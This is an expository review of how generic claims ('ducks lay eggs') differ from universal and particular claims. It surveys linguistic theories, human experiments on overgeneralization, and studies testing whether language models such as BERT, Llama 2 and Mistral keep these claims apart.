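# Do Language Models Keep Generic Claims Separate from Claims about Particular Instances?

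## Generic claims and claims about particular things

A generic claim, or generic, is a statement about a kind of thing, such as "dogs bark", without specifying how many members of the kind it covers. A particular claim is about a given individual, event or study. For example, "this dog is barking" is about one animal at one moment. A universal claim, such as "all dogs bark", is about every member of a kind, so one dog that never barks refutes it. Linguists and philosophers have studied these differences since at least the 1970s, and psychologists took them up later. Researchers now also ask whether language models treat these claims differently. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and chatbots run on these models.

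The question is difficult for two reasons. Speakers often use the same wording for generic and particular claims, so grammar alone is not enough to tell them apart. People also regularly mistake one kind of claim for the other, and the models learn from their writing.

### One noun, several levels

Small changes of wording move a claim a long way:

| Sentence | What it is about | What would make it false |
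|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | dogs as a kind, by way of its members | hard to say; a few silent dogs would not |
| All dogs bark | every dog | one dog that never barks |
| Most dogs bark | more than half of all dogs | silence from half of them or more |
| Dogs are barking outside | some particular dogs, now | no dogs barking outside |
| This dog barks | one dog, over many occasions | this dog's never barking |
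| Dinosaurs are extinct | the kind as a whole | a dinosaur still alive |

Quantifiers such as "all" and "most" indicate how many things a claim covers. Generics have no quantifier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that someone who asks how many ravens are black can be answered with "most ravens are black" but not with "ravens are black."

"This dog barks" is an in-between case because it is about one particular animal but generalizes over many occasions. Collacciani, Ravelli and Bolognesi (2024) give another example, "John drives to work every day", in *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales*.

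English has no form used only for generics. The most common form is the bare plural, a plural noun with no article or quantifier, but it can also be used for particular things. "Tigers are striped" is a generic, while "tigers are on the front lawn" is about a few particular tigers. Singular nouns also have both uses. "A tiger is striped" and "the lion is a predatory cat" are generics, while "a tiger is on the front lawn" and "the lion escaped yesterday from the zoo" are about particular animals. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, note that no known language has a word that exclusively marks a generic, in the way that "all" marks a universal claim.

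So a reader has to use other clues to tell whether a claim is generic or about particular instances. The best clue is the predicate, the part of the sentence that ascribes the property. The linguist Greg Carlson argued in 1977 that bare plurals tend to be read as generic when the property is lasting and as referring to particular instances when it is passing. For example, "students are intelligent" is about students in general, while "students are drunk" is about some students at a particular time. Tense often marks the same difference, as in "dogs bark" and "dogs are barking."

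The clue is not reliable, though. Intelligence is a lasting property, but a visitor who says "the tiger is intelligent" in front of a cage probably means the tiger in the cage. The choice of article matters too. "Famous semanticists sing German arias in the shower" is a generalization, while "a famous semanticist sings German arias in the shower" sounds like a claim about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this pair from the linguist Yael Greenberg. Both sentences have the same predicate, so the predicate alone cannot determine whether a sentence is generic.

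Two tests help distinguish generic claims from particular ones in doubtful cases. The first is to replace the noun with a broader one, which is sure to preserve truth only if the claim is particular. If tigers are on the front lawn, then animals are on the front lawn, but it does not follow from "tigers are striped" that animals are striped. The second test is to insert "usually". "Tigers are usually striped" means nearly the same as the original, whereas "tigers are usually on the front lawn" changes a claim about one situation into a claim about what happens regularly.

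In *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of web pages and academic papers, compiled to train language models, for generics at the start of a sentence. A grammatical filter found 14.3 million candidates. A second program, which they trained to recognize generics, accepted only 3.2 million of these. The gap does not measure how often bare plurals are about particular things, because the second program also rejected garbled text and used a strict threshold. But some of the rejected sentences did have the grammar of a generic while being about particular things, such as "blue arrows indicate acceleration", which in a caption is about the blue arrows in one diagram. Two human annotators also disagreed about "players get sets by asking another player for a specific card", which one called generic and the other called particular.

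The same counts suggest that most general claims about kinds in a language model's training text don't state how many members of the kind they cover. After filtering, the collection held about 83,000 generalizations with "all", 173,000 with "most", and 3.2 million with no quantifier. The exact ratio depends on the filters, but bare generics outnumbered the "all" sentences by nearly forty to one. The generics were also longer than textbook examples, averaging almost 17 words, and their most common content word was "people".

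Collacciani and colleagues treat genericity as a matter of degree. They had crowd workers rate nouns in context on a slider that ran from "a particular X" through "some" and "most" to "all". They did this because a yes-or-no label would give all generics the same label, even though "robins are birds" applies to every robin and "robins lay eggs" applies only to adult females.

One distinction among generics does not fit well on such a slider. "Tigers are striped" generalizes over members of the kind, so it licenses a default inference, a conclusion about an individual that one withdraws if the individual proves to be an exception. Told that there is a tiger next door, one may expect it to have stripes. "Tigers are widespread" and "dinosaurs are extinct" ascribe something to the kind itself, and no single tiger is widespread. Linguists call these direct kind predications. They can be identified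 by trying the singular with "a", since one can say "a tiger is striped" but not "a tiger is widespread". A reader who treats the two types alike will draw conclusions about individual tigers that make no sense. Most of the argument in the field concerns the generics that generalize over members, because it has proved hard to state when they are true.

### The puzzle of when a generic is true

Prevalence is the share of a kind's members that have a property. No prevalence threshold can determine which generics are true. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, but reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten humans are. Any threshold low enough to make the first generic true would also make the second true. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" and "Canadians are right-handed" present the same problem.

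"Ducks lay eggs" is true, though males and ducklings lay none. "Ducks are female" is not true, even though more ducks are female than lay eggs, since every duck that lays eggs is female and female ducklings lay none. So whether people accept a generic does not depend simply on how many members of the kind have the property.

A generic also can't be read as containing an unspoken "usually", because "books are usually paperbacks" is true but "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong. Theories of generics differ mainly over what determines whether a generic is true, besides how many members of the kind have the property. Candidates include what is normal for the kind and whether things have the property because they belong to that kind.

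These verdicts began as linguists' intuitions, and ordinary speakers usually, but not always, share them. Leslie and colleagues tested such sentences on 56 online volunteers, who agreed with generics of the duck type 85% of the time and with generics about rare dangers, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease", 77% of the time. They also agreed 38% of the time with sentences like "Canadians are right-handed", which linguists judge false.

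### How people blur the levels

The same experiment had a more surprising result. Leslie and colleagues wrote 72 test statements of six types and mixed them with 60 plain facts and falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Each participant saw any given property in one form only, with "some", with "all" or bare, and answered yes or no. For four of the types the generic is true and the matching universal claim is false, since there are always exceptions:

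| Type of property | Example | "Yes" to the generic | "Yes" to the "all" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, in all normal members | tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, in a minority | ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Common but incidental | cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Rare and dangerous | ticks carry Lyme disease | 77% | 14% |

Half the time, people agreed that all ducks lay eggs, or that all lions have manes. This is generic overgeneralization, which means accepting a universal claim because the matching generic is true. People did not make this error about car radios. Leslie and colleagues take the error as evidence that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, and that "all" requires an extra step that people sometimes fail to take. The figure for tigers is weaker evidence than the one for ducks, because the experimenters never checked whether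 participants knew that stripeless tigers exist.

In later experiments, the researchers tested more mundane explanations, such as that people took "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or only the females. They told 27 new participants how many animals there were ("there are 431 million ducks in the world") before asking, and acceptance of the duck type fell to 30%. Leslie and colleagues concede that some of the original effect may have come from such readings, though they add that a large number may just make people think harder. Another 16 participants, who were asked to paraphrase the sentences, hardly ever mentioned species or females, but they turned "all" sentences into bare generics on 36% of trials.

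Another experiment tested whether people accept universal claims such as "all ducks lay eggs" because they do not know the biology. Its 40 participants also took a quiz with sentences such as "male ducks lay eggs", which they rejected 84% of the time. Those who took the quiz after judging the universal claims had accepted those claims on 50% of trials, compared with 32% for those who took it first. The 32% overstates the error because it includes trials on which people got the biology wrong. In the group that took the quiz first, people rejected the sentence about males and then, within minutes, accepted the universal claim on 19% of trials. In the other group, people accepted the universal claim and then rejected the sentence about males on 40% of trials.

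That seems to me the most telling number in the paper, because ignorance cannot explain it. The samples are small and the effect comes from only eleven sentences, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The finding that the rate varies a good deal with the setting does hold up. Anyone who compares a language model with people on "all ducks lay eggs" therefore has to choose between people who answered without a reminder and people who had just been reminded about male ducks.

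Leslie and colleagues describe work by Hollander, Gelman and Star (2002), in which three-year-olds gave the same answers to "do all shoes have laces?", "do shoes have laces?" and "do some shoes have laces?". The children understood "all" when asked whether all the crayons were in the box, but not when asked about a whole kind. Four-year-olds and adults distinguished the three questions, at least with those items.

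A different blurring appears when people have no prior knowledge. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with invented animals that Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman published in 2010. One group read a generic, "lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. The other group read a percentage, such as "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true. The percentages were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

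People who heard the generic estimated the share at about 95% on average. For the group that judged truth, the experimenters averaged the percentages at which each person had said "true", and the result was about 70%. This figure is not a threshold for acceptance, because a person who said "true" at every level, down to one lorch in ten, would score 50, and a person who said "true" only when at least half the lorches had the property would score 70. An average of 70% is therefore compatible with a lot of acceptance at low levels, and some participants did accept the generic at 10% or 30%. When the statements used "most" instead of the bare plural, the gap between the two tasks disappeared.

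Generic claims can therefore lead hearers to overestimate how common a property is. A speaker who knows that a third of lorches have purple feathers can honestly say that lorches have purple feathers, and a hearer will conclude that nearly all of them do. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the example "parrots carry psittacosis", from which a hearer would reasonably conclude that most parrots are infected. They found the same asymmetry in children. Cella and colleagues repeated the test with 112 adults, adding a prevalence level of 100%, and found a very large asymmetry, close to two standard deviations. With another 213 adults, they found it equally for invented animals and invented groups of people.

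Earlier studies of memory also found that people who hear a quantified statement often recall it as a generic, and that they make this mistake more often than the opposite one. *Remembering Generalizations* (2026) investigates when people lose the quantifier. In the experiment, 1,189 adults listened to 16 statements about Zarpies, an invented group of people. Depending on the condition, the statements were generic, began with "all", "most" or "some", or were specific. Some participants recalled the statements after a short distraction and again a week later, while the others recalled them only after the week.

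The bias appeared for all three quantifiers, including "some", for which nobody had shown it before in adults. It was no larger after a week's delay. In all 615 trials where people had already turned a quantified statement into a generic in the first session, they failed to recover the right quantifier in the second. The experimenters conclude that people store the generic from the outset. People could also have lost the quantifier in the minutes before the first test, but slow forgetting over the week looks unlikely. The direction of the error matters more here than its timing, because dropping "some" turns a remark about a few Zarpies into one about Zarpies in general, whereas dropping "all" weakens the claim. The results compare generics with quantified statements, so they don't show how often people misremember a statement about one specific Zarpie as a generic.

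A language model can be judged by logic or by its likeness to people, and the two standards conflict. A logical model would always reject "all ducks lay eggs", while a humanlike one would accept it fairly often. A score of 50% is therefore a failure or a success depending on what the experimenter wanted to know. The inflation of generics is harder to grade because neither of its two steps is a logical mistake. People normally accept a generic like "lorches are purple" on thin evidence, and they normally take it to mean that the next lorch will probably be purple. The problem is that the two steps together lead from thin evidence to an expectation about a new lorch that the evidence doesn't support.

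### Terms for language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers can use surprisal to measure the probability a model assigns to "all" or "most" before "ducks lay eggs" without asking it a question, although the model may not label a likely sentence as true. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with suitable replies, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's internal states are the lists of numbers it computes for each word to make a prediction. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature such as genericity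 from those numbers. They can also change the numbers to see whether the output changes, which is called steering.

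## Theories of generics and what they predict for language models

Most linguists think a generic contains an unpronounced quantifier. Some philosophers think it describes the kind itself, while many psychologists trace it to a basic habit of generalizing. Others explain it in terms of probabilities. The theories place the difference between "tigers are striped" and "this tiger is striped" in different parts of language or thought, so they suggest different tests for a language model.

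### A hidden quantifier

In "lions usually have tails", the word "usually" connects two conditions, being a lion and having a tail. On the standard view, "a lion has a tail" has the same structure, with an unpronounced operator called Gen doing the work of "usually". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write its logical form like this:

Gen[x](lion(x); ∃y[tail(y) ∧ has(x, y)])

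The part before the semicolon, the restrictor, determines which things the sentence is about, in this case lions. The part after it, the matrix, gives the property. ∃y means "there is a y such that" and ∧ means "and", so the whole formula means roughly that if x is a lion, then typically x has a tail. Replacing Gen with "every" gives the universal claim. The particular claim "Leo has a tail" needs no operator, because the name takes the place of x.

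The best evidence for Gen comes from sentences with two generic meanings. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the region regularly produces typhoons, even if most typhoons start elsewhere. The words are the same, so the difference must lie in structure that the words don't show. Gen can explain the difference because its restrictor contains typhoons on one reading and the region on the other. Carlson first proposed a simpler operator that applied only to the predicate, but he gave it up in 1989 because it could not produce both meanings.

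Gen is hard to define. A popular approach defines it in terms of what is normal. On one version, "dogs have four legs" is true when every dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it, so three-legged dogs don't make the generic false. The theory also explains why someone who knows only that Fido is a dog may conclude that Fido has four legs.

But people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though it is not normal for a mosquito to carry it. They also accept "ducks lay eggs," even though a normal male duck lays none. Defenders reply that "ducks lay eggs" is tacitly about female ducks, but the same restriction would wrongly make "ducks are female" true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that tested the reply. If people restrict such sentences to one sex, they should accept a generic more readily when only the females have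 a property than when a random half of the kind has it. Participants showed no such preference, although other experiments give the restriction some support.

Any theory also has to explain why generics seem to express something like a law. Every American president so far has been male, but "American presidents are male" sounds misleading because it suggests a rule. Ralston gives this example in *Generic Explanations for Generics* and argues that explaining it requires neither Gen nor abstract kinds. On his account, the bare plural refers to actual members of the category, including future ones. Nobody can list future presidents, so only a general fact, such as a rule about who may hold the office, could make the sentence true now. Ralston adds that a speaker may say "firefighters wear protective clothing" only to describe firefighters up to now, while a hearer takes it as a rule that also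 covers new ones.

### A property of the kind

"Dinosaurs are extinct" ascribes extinction to the kind, without a hidden quantifier. Carlson, in his early work, and more recently the philosopher David Liebesman treat "tigers are striped" the same way, as ascribing stripes to the kind *tiger*. Its logical form is then just striped(tiger-kind), which has the same structure as "Shere Khan is striped".

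This theory is simple, and it explains why no known language has a word for Gen, because it says there is no such operator. It also easily handles "mosquitoes are widespread and irritating", which has one subject even though only the kind can be widespread and individual mosquitoes irritate people. Sentences such as "cats lick themselves" are harder for it to explain. If "cats" names a single thing, the sentence should mean that cats lick cats, but it means that each cat licks its own body.

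In *Generic Excluded Middle*, Kirkpatrick (2025) gives a different argument against the theory. A person named John is either happy or not happy. If "books" likewise names one thing, the kind, then either "books are paperbacks" or "books are not paperbacks" must be true. But neither is true, because books come in both forms. The same problem arises with "fair coins land heads" and "fair coins don't land heads."

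Gen avoids this result because "not" can apply either to the whole generalization or only to the predicate. "It is not the case that fair coins generally land heads" is true, while "fair coins generally don't land heads" is false. An analysis with only a subject and a predicate can't distinguish the two.

A defender can reply that kinds inherit some properties from their members and not others, so the kind *fair coin* inherits neither landing heads nor not landing heads. Kirkpatrick objects that the defender must still accept that the kind either lands heads or doesn't, which sounds like a contradiction. An account of how inheritance works would help, but Liebesman thinks no general account is possible. Another reply adds a hidden operator to the verb, which more or less concedes that Gen exists. Kirkpatrick does not regard the case against inheritance as decisive, but the argument does seem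 to defeat the simplest version of the theory, on which a generic works exactly like a sentence about John.

### The mind's default

Infants generalize about kinds in their first year, long before they can use "all" or "most". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposes that generics express this early way of generalizing, and that quantifiers are instructions to depart from it. On this view, a language needs a word for "all" but doesn't need one for Gen, because people generalize that way by default. The theory also fits people's tendency to accept "all ducks lay eggs", even though male ducks don't.

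In Leslie's account, how many members of a kind must have a property for a generic to be true depends on the type of property. Only a few need to have it if it is striking, as dangerous properties are, or characteristic, meaning the sort of thing people expect to learn about such a kind, like how an animal reproduces. The exceptions must also merely lack the property, not have a rival one in its place. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because drakes just don't lay eggs, but "ducks are female" is not true because drakes have the rival property of being male. For other types of property, such as the redness of barns, nearly all members must have the property.

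Leslie also argues that Gen cannot be an ordinary quantifier, because quantifiers are sensitive only to numbers. If exactly as many ducks laid eggs as were female, "most ducks lay eggs" and "most ducks are female" would have to be true or false together, but "ducks lay eggs" would still be true and "ducks are female" false. Scholars disagree about how far Leslie's theory departs from the standard view. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues class it as a rival to quantifier theories, while Kirkpatrick lists it among the proposals about what Gen means.

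Some of the best support comes from a study by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. People gave similar estimates of how many ducks lay eggs and how many are female. But when told only that Quacky is a duck, they were more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female. Prevalence alone doesn't easily explain this difference.

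The default theory's weak point is its inference from how children learn generics to what generics mean. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *Essays on Genericity*, argues that inborn knowledge of grammar can explain everything about how children acquire generics that the default theory explains, and more. Leslie's conditions are also loose, because without a measure of how characteristic or striking a property is, the theory can't predict how many people will accept a given sentence.

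### Probabilities

The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed in the 1990s that a generic can be true in two ways. "Tigers are striped" is true because a randomly chosen tiger is more likely than not to have stripes. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true because a mosquito is more likely to carry it than another insect is. In both cases, Cohen counts only members that have the property or some relevant alternative to it. If the alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of bearing young, drakes are not counted, and "ducks lay eggs" easily qualifies as true.

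The probability condition alone would make "bees are sterile" true, since most bees are sterile workers. Cohen therefore requires the condition to hold in every salient part of the kind, and it fails for queens, which are not sterile. In *Generics and Mental Representations*, Cohen (2004) argues that which parts are salient depends on how people mentally represent the kind.

The standard counterexamples target the comparison with other kinds. Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, but "humans are autistic" is not true. Or suppose fleas began to carry the West Nile virus at a higher rate than mosquitoes and came to outnumber all other insects. The average insect would then be more likely to carry the virus than a mosquito. The comparison would therefore make "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" false, although people could still catch it from them.

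In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2016) keep the idea that a generic is true if the prevalence p is above a threshold θ, but they don't fix θ, and the hearer treats every value of it as equally likely. A higher prevalence exceeds more of the possible thresholds, so a hearer who accepts the generic multiplies the prior probability of each prevalence by p and rescales the results to add up to 1. The speaker asserts the generic if it would bring the hearer closer to the truth than silence would.

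A small example shows how this account distinguishes generic claims about laying eggs from generic claims about sex. Suppose a hearer knows ten kinds of animal. In six of them no member lays eggs, and in the other four half the members do. The hearer has never encountered robins, and therefore assigns a probability of 0.6 that no robins lay eggs and a probability of 0.4 that half of them do.

| | Hearer's probability for the true prevalence (50%), before | After the generic | Probability that the speaker asserts it |
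|---|---|---|---|
| Robins lay eggs | 0.4 | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 0.71 |
| Robins are female | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50 |

"Robins lay eggs" rules out 0%, because 0% cannot exceed any threshold, so the hearer's probability for the right answer rises from 0.4 to 1. The hearer learns nothing from "Robins are female", because half the members of each of the ten kinds are female, so the speaker is equally likely to say it or stay silent. The last column uses the simplest setting of the model, in which the speaker chooses between the generic and silence in proportion to how well each serves the hearer.

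The same calculation works for rare dangers. If 99 kinds in 100 never carry malaria and 5% of mosquitoes do, hearing "mosquitoes carry malaria" raises the hearer's probability that the prevalence is 5% from 0.01 to 1, and the speaker asserts the generic 99% of the time. The model also explains why people find "robins are female" odd rather than plainly false. However, the theory needs a special notion of prevalence. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happened to have even social security numbers, the actual prevalence would be 100%, but "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false. Tessler and Goodman reply that the prevalence in their model, p, is the probability people would assign to the next justice having an even number, which is about 50%. The model's predictions therefore depend a good deal on beliefs about what causes what, which the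 model takes as given.

### Principled and merely statistical properties

"Barns have roofs" and "barns are red" are both true generics, but only the first describes a property barns have because they are barns. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues call a property principled if things have it by virtue of being members of their kind, and statistical if it is merely common among them. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, Carey and Prasada, 2021) lists several signs of the difference. People think something is wrong with a barn that has no roof, but not with one that isn't red. They also hear "a barn has a roof" as a generic and "a barn is red" as a remark about one barn.

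The most direct test adds a reason to the sentence. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics*, had 84 people rate 208 generics on a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true):

| Property | Bare generic | With "because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

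Most airplanes have wings and fewer have passengers at any given time, so the drop could merely reflect prevalence. It could also reflect cue validity, or how strongly having the property indicates that something belongs to the kind. Hu and colleagues therefore collected ratings of both, and the distinction remained when they controlled for them.

Some psychologists think nobody could learn this distinction by association, that is, by tracking how often things occur together. They argue that "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammar, so a learner couldn't tell from the form of the sentences to treat them differently. Prasada has gone further and suggested that an associative system might not even be able to represent the distinction. It would link airplanes more strongly to wings than to passengers, but the two links would differ only in strength.

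Haward and colleagues looked for evidence that the distinction is built into concepts of kinds. They showed 510 adults invented things, such as a furry animal called a blick. Some participants read a sentence that marked the fur as principled, such as "it has fur because it is a blick". Others read that almost all blicks have fur, or only that this one did. They all then saw a blick without fur. Those who had read a principled sentence were more inclined to think something was wrong with it, although nobody had told them what blicks ought to be like. So people apply the distinction even to a kind they have just learned about. However, adults have had decades to notice that "because it is a" and "there is something wrong with it" tend to go together, so the experiment doesn't show that the distinction is unlearned.

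Language models are an obvious test of the claim about learning, because they start with no concepts and learn from text. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings preserved the distinction even after controlling for prevalence. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) found that all twelve models rated principled types of property as more characteristic of their kinds. These results are strong evidence against the claim if a language model is an associative learner. A defender could deny that it is one, since a large network may build structure well beyond pairwise links, but the claim would then no longer apply to such networks.

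### Four ways of keeping the claims apart

Researchers already use these theories to design experiments on language models, as in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). "Keeping generic and particular claims apart" can mean at least four things, and each has its own test:

| What should differ | Evidence for separation | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | The model accepts "ducks lay eggs" but rejects "all ducks lay eggs" and "this drake lays eggs" | It accepts all three, or rejects the generic because of the drake |
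| Licensed inferences | Given "birds fly", it expects Tweety to fly, then withdraws this on learning that Tweety is a penguin | It keeps the conclusion, or never draws it |
| Internal representation | A probe separates generic from particular uses of new nouns and verbs, and steering along that difference changes the answers | The probe only detects tense or familiar words |
| Later behaviour | Learning that lorches have purple feathers affects what it expects of every lorch, while learning that one lorch was muddy today affects only that one | Both lessons spread to the whole kind, or both stay with one case |

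The theories about Gen, kinds and probabilities mostly concern truth conditions. A fair test of whether a model separates the generic "ducks lay eggs" from the false universal "all ducks lay eggs" has to include true universals such as "all ducks are birds", because a model that had only learned to reject sentences containing "all" would also reject the false one. The test must also confirm that the model correctly answers that drakes lay no eggs. If it does but still accepts "all ducks lay eggs", as people often do, it fails to separate the claims. This error is poor evidence for a default of the kind Leslie describes, since a model could have learned it from human writing.

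A model can pass this test and still be unable to draw the right inference about a duck named Quacky, since it may accept "ducks lay eggs" only because the sentence is familiar. The right inference is a default, which further information can overturn. By contrast, it is a deduction to conclude that Tweety flies from "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and the conclusion follows whatever premises are added. When the first premise is the generic "birds fly", the conclusion stands only until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken build their tests on this contrast. A model could also handle the contrast perfectly by following the pattern of the premises and still wrongly accept "all ducks lay eggs", because the pattern doesn't determine which generics are true.

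Good answers also don't show what happens inside the model. A model might store a separate verdict for each of thousands of sentences, with no internal feature that the generic ones share. A probe may find a clear difference between "tigers are striped" and "tigers are on the front lawn" that the model never uses when it answers questions, so a probe alone is weak evidence and steering is better. The theories predict little about a model's internal states, since they are about sentences and minds. If Gen is real, one could guess that the internal states for "tigers are striped" should resemble those for "tigers are usually striped", but a model could compute the right meaning in some other way.

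Later behaviour is the hardest to judge, because it is often reasonable to generalize from one case. Someone who sees several two-legged wugs (an invented kind of animal) may well conclude that wugs have two legs, but seeing a wug with a broken wing gives them little reason to think other wugs have broken wings. Tessler and Goodman use this example to show that how far one should generalize depends on the property. The muddy lorch in the table is therefore a better test than a lorch with purple feathers, because purple feathers might be typical of lorches.

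A model may interpret a sentence correctly in conversation but generalise wrongly after being trained on it. When "this lorch is muddy" is in the conversation, the model can use the word "this" to limit the claim to one lorch. After training, the sentence is no longer in front of it, and the changes to its weights may link mud to lorches in general. Conversely, a model may limit what it learns about one lorch to that lorch, yet still answer yes when asked whether all ducks lay eggs.

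## Experiments on exceptions and on inferences from a kind to its members

Some experiments test truth conditions, such as whether a language model treats "ducks lay eggs" as if it meant "all ducks lay eggs". Others test inferences, such as whether a model answers that Tweety, a bird, can fly, but changes its answer when told that Tweety is a penguin. Most published scores are poor, but many depend heavily on how the experimenters asked and graded the questions.

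### Early tests with quantifiers

Ralethe and Buys (2022) were the first to study generic overgeneralization in language models, in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early models trained to predict hidden words. They put a blank before thousands of generics about animals, as in "___ lions have manes", and recorded the words each model ranked highest. BERT's top five were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many". RoBERTa's were "some", "most", "all", "many" and "even".

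Ralethe and Buys's main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a quantifier always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BERT scored about 0.33 both on generics true of a minority, such as the one about manes, and on those true of a majority. RoBERTa scored 0.33 on the minority generics and 0.43 on the majority ones. Ralethe and Buys then trained both models further on facts about animals, and all four scores fell to about 0.14 or 0.15. They concluded that the models overgeneralize and that factual knowledge reduces this overgeneralization.

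The results don't support either conclusion well. Ralethe and Buys counted "some", "few" and "many" as signs of overgeneralization along with "all". But "some ducks lay eggs" is true, as Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*. The models also had to fill the blank, so they could not produce the bare generic. And a lower score doesn't mean that a model has learned about exceptions. After the extra training, RoBERTa's first guess was "male", which makes the sentence about lions true, but BERT's was "mountain", and mountain lions have no manes.

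Ralethe and Buys also trained the models to distinguish generics from sentences about particular events, such as "a pitbull mauled a child". BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 90% to 95% of the generics held out of training. They also classified "all ducks lay eggs" as a generic, which Ralethe and Buys count as further overgeneralization. But the models had only two labels to choose from, and a claim about every duck is closer to a generic than to a claim about one pitbull. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can be trained to tell claims about kinds from claims about individuals than that the models overgeneralize.

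Allaway and colleagues counted only the step from a generic to a universal claim as overgeneralization. They used language models to write about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics, and had people check a sample. The exceptions to "birds can fly" included both ostriches and birds with broken wings. Many models overgeneralized, and, as with people, mentioning exceptions did not entirely stop them. The models also drew conclusions about individuals from generics, but they less consistently revised those conclusions when given a counterexample, such as a penguin named Bob who can't fly.

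Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, tested how many members of a kind a model treats a generic as covering. They collected 1,837 generic sentences and paired each with the quantifier people prefer for it. They first measured surprisal in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. A model that handles quantifiers correctly should assign lower surprisal to "no unicycles clean dishes" than to "all unicycles clean dishes". But the models mostly favored "some", "most" and "all", whatever the sentence was about.

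That is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems. Studies of brain activity have found that people's immediate reactions to a sentence are also fairly insensitive to its quantifier, even though their considered judgements are not. Collacciani and colleagues therefore also asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to pick the "most truthful" of five versions of each sentence:

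| Quantifier people prefer | Example | Llama 2 agrees | Mistral agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unicycles clean dishes | 28% | 69% |
| Few | Smugglers transport umbrellas | 9% | 0% |
| Some | Oranges are used for juice | 75% | 82% |
| Most | Clocks are round | 20% | 0% |
| All | Whales are mammals | 0% | 16% |

Both models chose "some" far too often. However, "some whales are mammals" is logically true, even if odd to say, so it is a safe answer to a question about truthfulness. Llama 2's score of zero on the last row therefore doesn't mean it would deny that all whales are mammals.

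In another test, the generic came first and the models completed inferences such as "birds fly, therefore...". Both models now chose "most" and "all" more often, and "no" and "few" much less. The drop in "no" is trivial because the premise rules it out. The shift toward "most" and "all" is more interesting because people who are told that lorches have purple feathers similarly conclude that nearly all lorches do. These small models, with 7 billion parameters each, were poor at judging how much of a kind a familiar generic covers, but they did treat a generic premise as covering a large part of it.

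### When any added sentence changes the answer

A model that treats "birds fly" as a universal claim should reject it when told that penguins don't fly. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* with seven open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and OpenHermes. Each trial started with a conversation that contained a question, such as whether birds fly, and the answer "yes". The experimenters then added a statement such as "penguins don't fly" and asked again. They used about 650 everyday generics, with about 19,000 examples and exceptions, and 260 abstract pairs such as "birds have property P" and "eagles do not have property P".

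All seven models agreed with the generics significantly less often after an exception, and four never agreed on the abstract pairs. But agreement also fell when the added sentence supported the generic ("owls fly") or had nothing to do with it ("hoes can be used to cut grass"), so the drop after exceptions is not good evidence that the models read generics as universal claims. On the abstract generics, Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% after a supporting example, and five models fell below 20% after an irrelevant sentence. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets of generics after irrelevant sentences.

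Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins. People withdraw only the conclusion that a particular bird, Tweety, flies. A model that drops the generic is therefore behaving less like a person and more like a classical logician who takes "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly".

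But much of the change was probably just instability. When a model had at first rejected an everyday generic and the experimenters asked again with an exception added, the models accepted the generic more often than before, although an exception is no reason to accept a generic. Llama 2, Starling and Mixtral also stopped accepting "stimulants can be used to treat ADHD", which is compatible with any number of patients whom stimulants don't help. The instability persisted when the experimenters left the first question and answer out of the conversation, which suggests that the models weren't changing their answers just because they had been asked twice.

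OpenHermes is a partial counterexample. It kept agreeing that birds have property P after every supporting or irrelevant example, and stopped agreeing only after exceptions. But this doesn't show that it treats generics as universal claims. If all someone knows about property P is that eagles lack it, they have good reason to doubt that birds in general have it. Hearing that penguins can't fly is different, because people already know that most birds fly.

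### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

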